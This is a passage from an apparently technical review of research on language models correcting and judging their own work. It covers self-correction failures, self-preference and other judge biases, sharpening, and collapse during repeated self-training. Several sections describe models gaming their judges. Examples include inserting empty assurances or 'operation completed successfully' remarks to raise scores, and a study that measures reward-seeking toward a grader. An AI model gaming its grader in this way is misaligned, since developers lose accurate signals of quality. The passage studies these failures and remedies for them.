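| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the known answers are used to tell a model which of its answers are wrong, it has no occasion to change a right one. On the multiple-choice common-sense test, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates one of the options. Without this help, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones.

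Llama 2 70B scored 62.0% on GSM8K before revising its answers. After one round of revision, it scored between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on which of three review prompts it received. A majority vote among nine independent GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2%, compared with 83.0% when copies of the model used nine responses to debate one another.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of Self-Refine's successes, writing a text that includes a long list of concepts. The feedback prompt had explained the requirements more fully than the original request. When they moved this information into the original request, first answers scored 81.8, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1.

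When a model fails to correct an answer, it may have missed the mistake or been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the word "hypochlorite" disappears from the list halfway through. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right location only 53% of the time.

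The researchers then had PaLM 2 redo its solutions from the first wrong step. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. By simulating less accurate error locations, they estimated that corrections would outweigh new errors on most tasks once the location was right 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 located errors less accurately than that. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate a student's mistake even when they could see a correct solution.

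### The self-correction blind spot

Models also correct an error less often when it appears in their own response. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into the user's message or into the start of the model's answer. If the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objected and explained why the answer is 2. If the same sentence appeared as its own answer, the model simply stopped there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

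$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own response}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 15% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model from 2025.

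Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so without the prompt. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". Examples from reasoning models contain many corrections, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of them reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reflection-Tuning probably does not reduce the blind spot, since its student models are trained only on polished answers.

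The 64.5% figure describes errors that Tsui inserted. When models' own natural, uncorrected errors were presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The blind spot also matters less for scoring than for correcting errors while writing, because a judging prompt normally presents the response as a text to assess.

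A judge can still be too lenient towards answers it produced. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked a model whether answers were right and found a strong bias towards "yes" when the answers were its own. The paper's measures of bias and sensitivity imply that the model accepted about 60% of its own wrong answers. It accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers from elsewhere, 11% of easy ones and 2% of unrelated ones, while accepting at least 97% of right answers. These groups differ in more than authorship, because a model's own wrong answers are also the ones it finds most convincing.

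If a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers, filtering training data with it would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.7, even if the judge accepted every right answer.

### What has changed with reasoning models

Recent reasoning models correct themselves far more readily. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes even negative, in which case they recovered from errors in their own text more often than from errors in the user's. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 22% to 35% of their corrections began with a suspicion, before any explicit sign of an error. Standard models rarely corrected themselves this way. Many of the suspicions were false alarms, but some exposed errors that would otherwise have been missed.

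Models still miss many errors in their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They recreated each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment and ran the official test on it, so that they could compare the result with the agent's own check.

| Measure | Average over ten agents |
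|---|---|
| Solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which it detected an error | 61.4% |
| Right solutions that passed its check | 90.3% |
| Solutions passing its check that were actually right | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that it went on to repair | 49.4% |

A filter with these rates would help by multiplying the odds that a solution is right by about 2.3. But if a developer trained on every solution that passed, nearly half of those solutions would be wrong.

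The agents' accuracy rose by 25 points on average when they kept working after their first solution, and every agent improved. The 2023 finding that revision lowers accuracy therefore doesn't apply to these agents. They have an advantage over GPT-3.5 in Huang and colleagues' experiments because they can run a program and see whether it fails, which is partly an outside check even when the agent writes the test.

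Luo and colleagues also used a stronger teacher to improve checking. The student wrote a solution, the teacher checked and repaired it, and the student trained only on the part the teacher wrote. This raised the scores of three Qwen3.5 students by 10 to 17 points. It beat training on the teacher's complete solutions by 4 to 9 points, which supports Kumar and colleagues' finding that a student learns to correct errors best from its own mistakes.

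In *ReFlect* (2026), more than 90% of the reflections by a Qwen and a Llama model were stock statements that everything was on track, and reflection changed the answer in only 1 of 120 runs. More capable models may not be better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. That result needs to be confirmed with larger samples and more models, which the paper leaves to future work.

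### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles and then compare their summaries with ones by the other models and by people. When any two models compared their own summaries with each other's, their average preferences for their own added up to more than 100%. Unbiased preferences would add up to 100%, so at least one of the two models must have been biased.

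Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same linear trend. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author. The researchers regard these results as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but not as proof.

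Summaries have no answer key, so a model that prefers its own summaries may simply write better ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the same objection to early measurements, since a strong model may be right to choose its own output over a weak model's every time. Chen, Wei and colleagues addressed this problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Eleven models judged their own responses against those of seven others.

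Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, and when they preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. Stronger models made fewer errors, but they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was correct 96.6% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

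The two mathematics figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose the model's answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. In the other four, it chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. When it chooses its own answer, it is therefore right 96.5% of the time. Always choosing the model's answer would be right 96% of the time, so the judging has added almost no information.

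Chen and colleagues found that models showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. They tested models up to early 2025, including some early reasoning models, so their results do not establish how strong the bias is in the leading models of late 2026.

Self-preference, a model's bias toward its own text over other authors', affects some training methods more than others. In ordinary self-rewarding, the same model writes both responses in a pair, so this bias cannot determine which one is labeled better. In Refine-n-Judge, the model compares its own rewrite with the existing answer in the dataset, so the bias could lead it to accept a worse rewrite.

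### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour answers written by a student model that was trained on text from the judge or a closely related model. The student may have picked up the judge's phrasing, structure and habits from that text. Silva and colleagues list this effect, called preference leakage, among the recurring biases of model judges.

An experiment with two teachers and two judges is enough to reveal a judge's bias toward models trained on its own answers. Suppose one student trains on GPT-4's answers and another on Claude's, and both answer the same questions. If GPT-4 picks its own student's answers 58% of the time and Claude picks them only 46% of the time, the 12-point difference can't come from the quality of the answers, because both judges compared the same ones. The difference could still come from the judges favoring different kinds of answers in general, so the experiment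 should also vary the teachers.

Leakage could have affected the results of both Reflection-Tuning and Open Character Training, because the teacher, or a model from the same company, judged the students. Human comparisons and benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. Leakage may be one reason GPT-4 favoured the Selective Reflection-Tuning model more strongly than people did.

Using a judge from another model family removes the most obvious source of both biases, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because unrelated models can make the same errors and can both favour long answers. The new judge's strength also matters, as Song and colleagues found with mixed pairs of writers and verifiers. A panel of models can help too. Silva and colleagues describe one that scored judgements and discarded the unreliable ones, raising precision on a test of judges by more than 15%.

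### Position, length and tone

The order of two answers can determine which one a model chooses. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Song and colleagues found a smaller bias in their comparisons, where base models chose the first response 56% of the time on average.

If a developer shuffles the order of the answers in each pair and asks for only one verdict, any verdict that depends on the order is effectively random. A fixed order is worse, because if the rewritten answer always comes second and the judge tends to favour that position, the dataset fills up with rewrites regardless of their quality.

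The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge to compare each pair twice, with the order swapped. Chen and colleagues recorded a tie when the judge picked different winners, while Panickssery and colleagues averaged the model's confidence over both orders. Discarding the pairs whose winner changed with the order would have left 75% of GPT-4's comparisons but only 11% of Llama 2's. Swapping corrects for position but not for errors that the judge makes in both orders.

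Averaging repeated verdicts has a similar limit, because it makes a judge's frequent errors even more frequent. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent verdicts would accept it only 10% of the time. But if the judge accepts another wrong answer 80% of the time, the vote would accept it 98% of the time. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that rules based on nine samples could make a model's checks stricter or more lenient, but with every version the model turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Adding a safeguard based on the model's confidence made the net effect positive in nearly every round.

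Judges also tend to favor longer responses. AlpacaEval's length correction removes most of this effect from a benchmark score, but it does not relabel individual pairs. A developer making training data therefore has to control length when choosing the pairs, as Meta-Rewarding did.

A confident tone can mislead a judge that cannot check the facts. Silva and colleagues also mention a bias towards concreteness, or specific detail. A response stating that Dar es Salaam has been Tanzania's capital since a particular year would sound better informed than a hesitant but correct "Dodoma, I think". Swapping the order of the responses or correcting for length would not help, but giving the judge a reference answer would. Repeated training can make the problem worse by producing wrong answers that the judge finds increasingly convincing.

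Models also tend to give high scores when they rate responses one at a time. In Song and colleagues' tests, every model gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. When many responses get full marks, the scores give little basis for choosing among them. Training can make a judge even more generous, as happened in Meta-Rewarding.

### Needless and drifting revision

A model that has to keep revising may damage a good answer. In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked answers through repeated revisions and found three problems: redundant revision, which wastes computation by leaving a right answer unchanged; drift, in which the answer switches between right and wrong; and stubbornness, in which the model keeps the same wrong answer throughout. The pattern varied greatly between models. On GSM8K, 94.3% of GPT-4's revision sequences were stable, compared with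 11% of Llama 2 7B's.

Their method uses GPT-3.5 as an instructor that compares the answers before and after each revision. If the answers differ, it selects the better one. If they agree, it stops the process when they look reasonable and requests a new attempt when they look wrong. The table gives the average accuracy of five models on two sets of mathematics problems, which they solved by writing programs. The averages were calculated from the individual results.

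| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 62.9% | 1 |
| Repeated revision using feedback from tools | 60.3% | 9 |
| Majority vote of eight attempts | 66.3% | 8 |
| Instruct-of-Reflection | 67.8% | 7.3 |

Much of the benefit came from choosing between the old and new answers, and accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average without this step. The early-stopping rule hardly affected accuracy, but it cut the number of rounds from 4 to 2.2. The advantage over a simple vote was only 1.5 points. All five models date from 2023, and for the Llama models the instructor was an outside judge.

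Whether revision helps depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the share of right first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and b the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)r - ab$$

which is positive only when a is below r/(r + b). In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its right ones. At those rates, revision would pay off only if fewer than a quarter of the first answers were right.

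*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that, on medium-difficulty questions that require combining several facts, reflection helped when most of a model's sampled answers were wrong and often did harm when half or more were right. Revising a whole dataset is therefore most likely to damage the examples that were already good.

A model can also reach the right answer within a long chain of reasoning and then end with a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (2026) calls this answer drift and proposes a training method that penalises it. Detecting drift by this definition requires knowing the correct answer.

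### Predicting their own behaviour

A developer might try to avoid some of these errors by asking a model how reliable it is. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested how well 18 models could predict their own behaviour, including whether they would answer a question correctly and whether a change to the prompt would alter their answer. It compared each prediction with what the model did over repeated samples.

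GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple mathematics problem. When the researchers added a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten, although both had predicted that the addition would not change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for one task would use one of Python's common built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

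Raw accuracy can make a model's predictions about its own answers look better than they are. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses the model's overall tendencies but ignores the particular question. The models generally beat this rule, though by limited margins. More capable models were not always better, and some smaller models beat several leading ones at predicting whether an answer would change.

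Reinforcement learning on such predictions improved the overall scores of models from three open families, with some improvement on tasks outside the training data. Experiments with transfer between models suggest that much of the gain could come from better general knowledge of how language models behave, so the researchers do not conclude that the models had learned to observe their own workings.

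## What repeated training on self-judgements does

One round of training on a flawed judge's verdicts includes some bad examples. Over several rounds the effect compounds, because each round trains the model towards whatever the judge accepted in the previous one. The gains add up if the judge's scores track quality, but otherwise the model gets better at producing the errors that the judge misses. Experiments have found both outcomes, sometimes within a single training run.

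### Sharpening

It isn't obvious that a model can learn anything from its own verdicts. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that self-training can't create information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it instead makes existing knowledge easier to reach. In what they call sharpening, training shifts probability towards the responses that the model already scores highly. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model:

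$$r_{self}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{base}(y \mid x)$$

A model can easily calculate this score for a given response, but it can't easily find the response with the highest score, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". Always choosing the most likely next token produces the "A" answer, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and misses the "B" answer, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Sampling several complete answers and comparing their scores can find the "B" answer.

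A developer can build this search into the weights by sampling many responses to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the most probable one. Reinforcement learning can do the same job. With this reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{base}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

If three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.5, the exponent is 3 and the new probabilities are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most likely response gains probability whether or not it is right, so sharpening helps only when probable responses tend to be good.

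For each combination of model and task that the researchers plotted, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the most probable of 50 responses improved the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on competition mathematics and 12% on logic questions, but by only 2% on GSM8K. The baseline was the untrained model choosing its most likely token at each step. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers picked combinations that had looked promising without training and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

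In other cases, choosing the most probable response from a larger sample lowered accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B was sometimes too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response.

Sharpening also works only if the best response appears in the samples. If its probability is one in a thousand, the model has to write about a thousand responses to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/π_base(y*), where y* is the model's most likely response. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

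### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory to repeated rounds. The reward is again the log-probability of the response, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, where the model writes a verdict and a score. The main theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final model is unsure of its own likeliest response, y*, meaning that it gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is the sum of a constant term S and a shrinking term D, divided by a factor that grows with the amount of data:

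$$\text{share of unsure prompts} \;\lesssim\; \frac{S + D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad D_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here T is the number of rounds and n is the number of samples in each. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the next most likely one, and c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round. For the starting model π₀, κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y*), which is large when that model assigns low probability to its most likely responses.

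The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the paper concludes that repetition overcomes a poor start. However, its definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the constant term beside it, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

The theorem's guarantee also concerns only how confident a model is in its most likely response, not whether that response is correct. A model that names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania 99% of the time would satisfy it just as well as one that names the correct city, Dodoma, equally often. Whether confidence brings accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

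### Two experiments on grade-school mathematics

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained the Qwen3 4B base model on GSM8K. The model wrote six worked solutions to each problem and was then given each one in a new prompt with the question "Is the answer correct?" The log-probability it gave to "Yes" was the reward, and reinforcement learning made solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The model always judged with its current weights, so training changed how it judged solutions as well as how it wrote them.

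Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. Across six runs, it stayed close to that of a control model rewarded using the known answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about equally well. Sharpening is a plausible explanation, since the training supplied no new information about mathematics and the gain came quickly.

The researchers then kept training far beyond this point. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and less related to the problems, as the model learned which phrases made its own judge more likely to agree. Some solutions repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

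*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found no initial period of improvement. The experiment used Qwen3 models on the same mathematics problems but suppressed their reasoning by switching off thinking mode and requiring a final answer and a trace of the working in a fixed format. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1. DPO then trained it to prefer answers that scored at least 0.5 over those that scored less. Zhou compared the results with the known answers, which neither the judge nor the training process received.

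For the 4B model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938 on the full test set, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The model gave about as many wrong answers as before, but the judge accepted 91% of them, up from 65%. The accepted wrong answers had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than before training, so length bias doesn't explain the result. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points. This suggests that training on the judge's verdicts, rather than DPO itself, inflated the pass rate.

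### Room for error

Zhou explains the size of the problem by how many wrong answers the model has to work with. As in the arithmetic of filtering, let t be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones. If a is the model's accuracy, the judge's pass rate is at + (1 − a)f. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

$$\text{gap} = at + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a$$

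The gap is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. It reaches its maximum of 1 − a only if the judge accepts every answer. In one run of the 4B experiment, a was 0.20, f was 0.91 and t was 0.97 after training, which gives a gap of 0.72 out of a maximum of 0.80.

No pass rate can exceed 1, so the ceiling holds by arithmetic whatever the experiments find. The experiments can measure how close the gap gets to the ceiling. The table gives accuracy before training, the ceiling that accuracy implies, and the gap after training.

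| Setting | Accuracy before | Ceiling | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3 4B, with chain of thought | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When the model could use chain-of-thought reasoning before answering, there was little inflation, and none on TruthfulQA. Inflation was low because the model gave few wrong answers. The judge was still unreliable, accepting 54% of those wrong answers after training.

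Low initial accuracy isn't enough to make the judge's pass rate rise. Zhou ran the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, changing only the random seed. The model's accuracy started at 0.24 in every run, but the judge's pass rate rose in only three, from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86. In the other two, it stayed level or fell slightly. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect because it was a strict judge from the start, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers.

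The ceiling also can't explain why Rentschler and Roberts got such a different result at first. Their model started at about 30% accuracy, with as much room for error as Zhou's 8B model. The more likely reason is that their model could write out its working. This let it find correct solutions, and writing one was an easy way to make "Yes" more probable. Zhou's models couldn't find many more right answers by reasoning, so the main way to raise their score was to make their errors more convincing. The two studies also differ in training method and in whether the model had already been fine-tuned, but Zhou's comparison of answers with and without chain of thought supports this explanation.

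High accuracy does not protect a model permanently either. Rentschler and Roberts's model passed 90% accuracy, which put the ceiling on the gap below 0.1, but the model later collapsed, and the ceiling rose again as accuracy fell. Zhou calculates the ceiling from accuracy before training and assumes that training doesn't change accuracy. That assumption held for two to five rounds but would not have held in the longer run.

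The gap between judged and true pass rates can open without repeated training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and choose the one it rated highest. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. With 16, the difference was 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Developers make the same kind of selection when they sample many responses and keep the one the judge rates highest.

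### Panels, known answers and independent solutions

Using several judges, in the hope that a trick that works on one will fail on another, did not prevent collapse when Rentschler and Roberts tried it. They averaged the verdicts of the model in training and three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but long training still led to collapse, with formulaic solutions that most of the judges endorsed.

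Zhou tried a stricter rule, accepting an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all approved it. In the run reported in most detail, this panel accepted 44% of the model's wrong answers before self-training and 55% after it. Three independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 47%, so most of the panel's failure came from those individual error rates and only a small part from mistakes the judges shared. When Zhou trained the model on the panel's verdict, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which was not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

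Information from outside the model worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the long run with known answers in 10% of evaluations, and slipped only slightly with 1%. The researchers think the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness, though their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Stopping early also avoids the collapse, but a developer needs some known answers to see when accuracy starts to fall.

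*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar anchor for a less tidy task. The model predicts what a computer system will return after an agent's action, and a judge scores the prediction on five criteria. During training, the model began inserting remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the prediction more accurate. The team added programs that check some predictions for strict correctness, and combined the judge's scores with the programs' results in a ratio of nine to one. They also told the judge to require exact matches where the output was predictable, so that self-praise there would not raise the score.

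Zhou's remedy requires the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only a match. This doesn't require known answers. When the prompt only told the judge to work the problem out and reject when uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer first cut this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the model's answer. Hiding the model's answer gave much the same result. Zhou concludes that the judge had been able to solve the problems all along, but that seeing a plausible answer made it more likely to agree.

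The size of the benefit depends on how well the judge can solve the problem. If its answer is independent of the model's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the model got wrong. On GSM8K, s was about 0.93, which limits false positives to 7%. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased the 1.7B judge's from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the small judge's own programs were wrong.

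Committing to an answer first also partly changes the task from judging to solving, which takes more computation. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens and the independent solver up to 2,048, so some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning. The method suits problems with a single answer that a program can match, and it does little to protect against errors that the writer and judge share.

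When the independent solution was used as the training reward, there were no false positives among about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed flat. Its reasoning was still suppressed, so it had little scope to learn better answers. Where known answers exist, including them in a few evaluations seems the more useful remedy, since Rentschler and Roberts's model kept its accuracy gains.

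What the judge is asked also matters. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts showed the model each problem with its correct answer during training, then gave it a random answer in the test. Models rewarded for correctness, whether checked against known answers or by the judge, had learned to justify whatever answer they saw. When the judge was instead asked whether the solution led logically from the question to its answer, the model solved more than 80% of the test problems despite the false hint.

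### Loss of variety and model collapse

Sharpening concentrates probability on one response by design. This may be harmless for a mathematics problem with one answer, but a user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of variety in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on short stories for 200 steps, using a reward model built from human preferences. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When they trained it to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a different reward model, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

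The judge in these experiments learned from people, so the problem can arise without self-judgement. A judge that reads one response at a time can't detect it, because a single reply that opens with "Okay" is fine. You have to compare many replies to see that the model now opens this way constantly.

The remedy, called Dynalize, adds that comparison. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. Another model checks every response against the current list. The reward becomes

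$$r_t(x,y) = r_{RM}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score, h_j is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

| Training | Counselling, best score | Counselling, final score | Stories, best score | Stories, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
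| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The scores come from benchmarks that were not used in training. Dynalize raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but did not eliminate it. It can act only on habits that the penalty-writing model notices. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found did not prevent new reward hacking.

Even without a judge, rare kinds of text gradually disappear when each model trains on text sampled from its predecessor, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose that 1% of the answers to a question are of an unusual but valid kind, and each round trains on 100 sampled answers. The chance that the sample contains none of the unusual kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copied its training data exactly would never produce that kind of answer again, and neither would its successors.

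The spread of a quantity such as answer length shrinks in a similar way. If each model fits a normal distribution to n values sampled from the previous one, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With 100 values per round, 37% of the variance is expected to remain after 100 rounds.

Keeping some of the original data limits the loss. If the original variance is 1 and a share w of each round's examples comes from the original data, then, ignoring any drift in the average, the variance v after round k follows

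$$v_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\big((1-w)\,v_k + w\big)$$

With 100 examples per round, ten of them original, the variance settles at about 0.91 instead of falling towards zero. Unusual answers can also return, because the original examples still contain some. Real language models don't copy their data exactly, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its speed. Li and colleagues' instruction backtranslation also includes the human-written examples in each round of training. Keeping original examples preserves variety in the data, but it doesn't correct a judge that prefers the wrong answers.

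### When the judge learns from the model's output

Developers often retrain the reward model between rounds so that it keeps up with the model it judges. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) shows that retraining can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of removing them if the model concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates. The model's responses become the reward model's next training data, so the model influences its future judge. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan call this failure alignment collapse. It comes from the model exploiting its judge's mistakes, unlike model collapse, which comes from passive drift.

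Their analysis treats the process as a game in which the model moves first and the reward model adapts. A model that took the adaptation into account would maximise

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \langle \bar{g}, I(x,y) \rangle$$

The first term is the current score. In the second, I is the change that training on this response would make to the reward model's parameters φ, and ḡ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the model's scores overall. Suppose the reward model gives a response 8 when its true worth is 5. Retraining on an accurate label would lower the score, so training that included the second term would discount the response now. Standard training omits that term and rewards the response at the full 8.

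The proposed method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds back an approximation of the missing term. One version needs accurate preference labels to calculate how much the reward model overrates a response. Another version, which needs fewer resources, uses the change in the reward model's predictions after its last retraining. If the predicted preference for a response fell, this version treats the response as overrated and lowers its ranking.

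Gauthier and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.2 1B for 500 rounds, using a frozen copy of the same model in place of human labellers. Qwen3.5 9B then compared answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. The version with accurate labels won 440 comparisons against standard training and lost 256. The cheaper version won 242 and lost 201. If it were only as good as standard training, chance would produce a lead this large only about 3% of the time. The researchers trained only the reward model's last layer. In their smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, so a larger reward model might have needed the correction less.

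Even standard training in this experiment used fresh labels from a fixed source. In strict self-evaluation, the judge's next training data also depends on its own judgements, so if it overrates a response, that data may never include a label that reveals the error.

### Learning to please the grader

Long training can also change what a model responds to. One model may try to do what its developers want, while another may try to do whatever its grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so training does not favour the first. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

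Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader and users had to disagree because a model told only that the grader likes a certain style might reasonably infer that users like it too. They instilled these beliefs through training instead of stating them in a prompt because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test.

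If R is how often a copy uses the style in question, the measure is

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers it}) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader opposes it})$$

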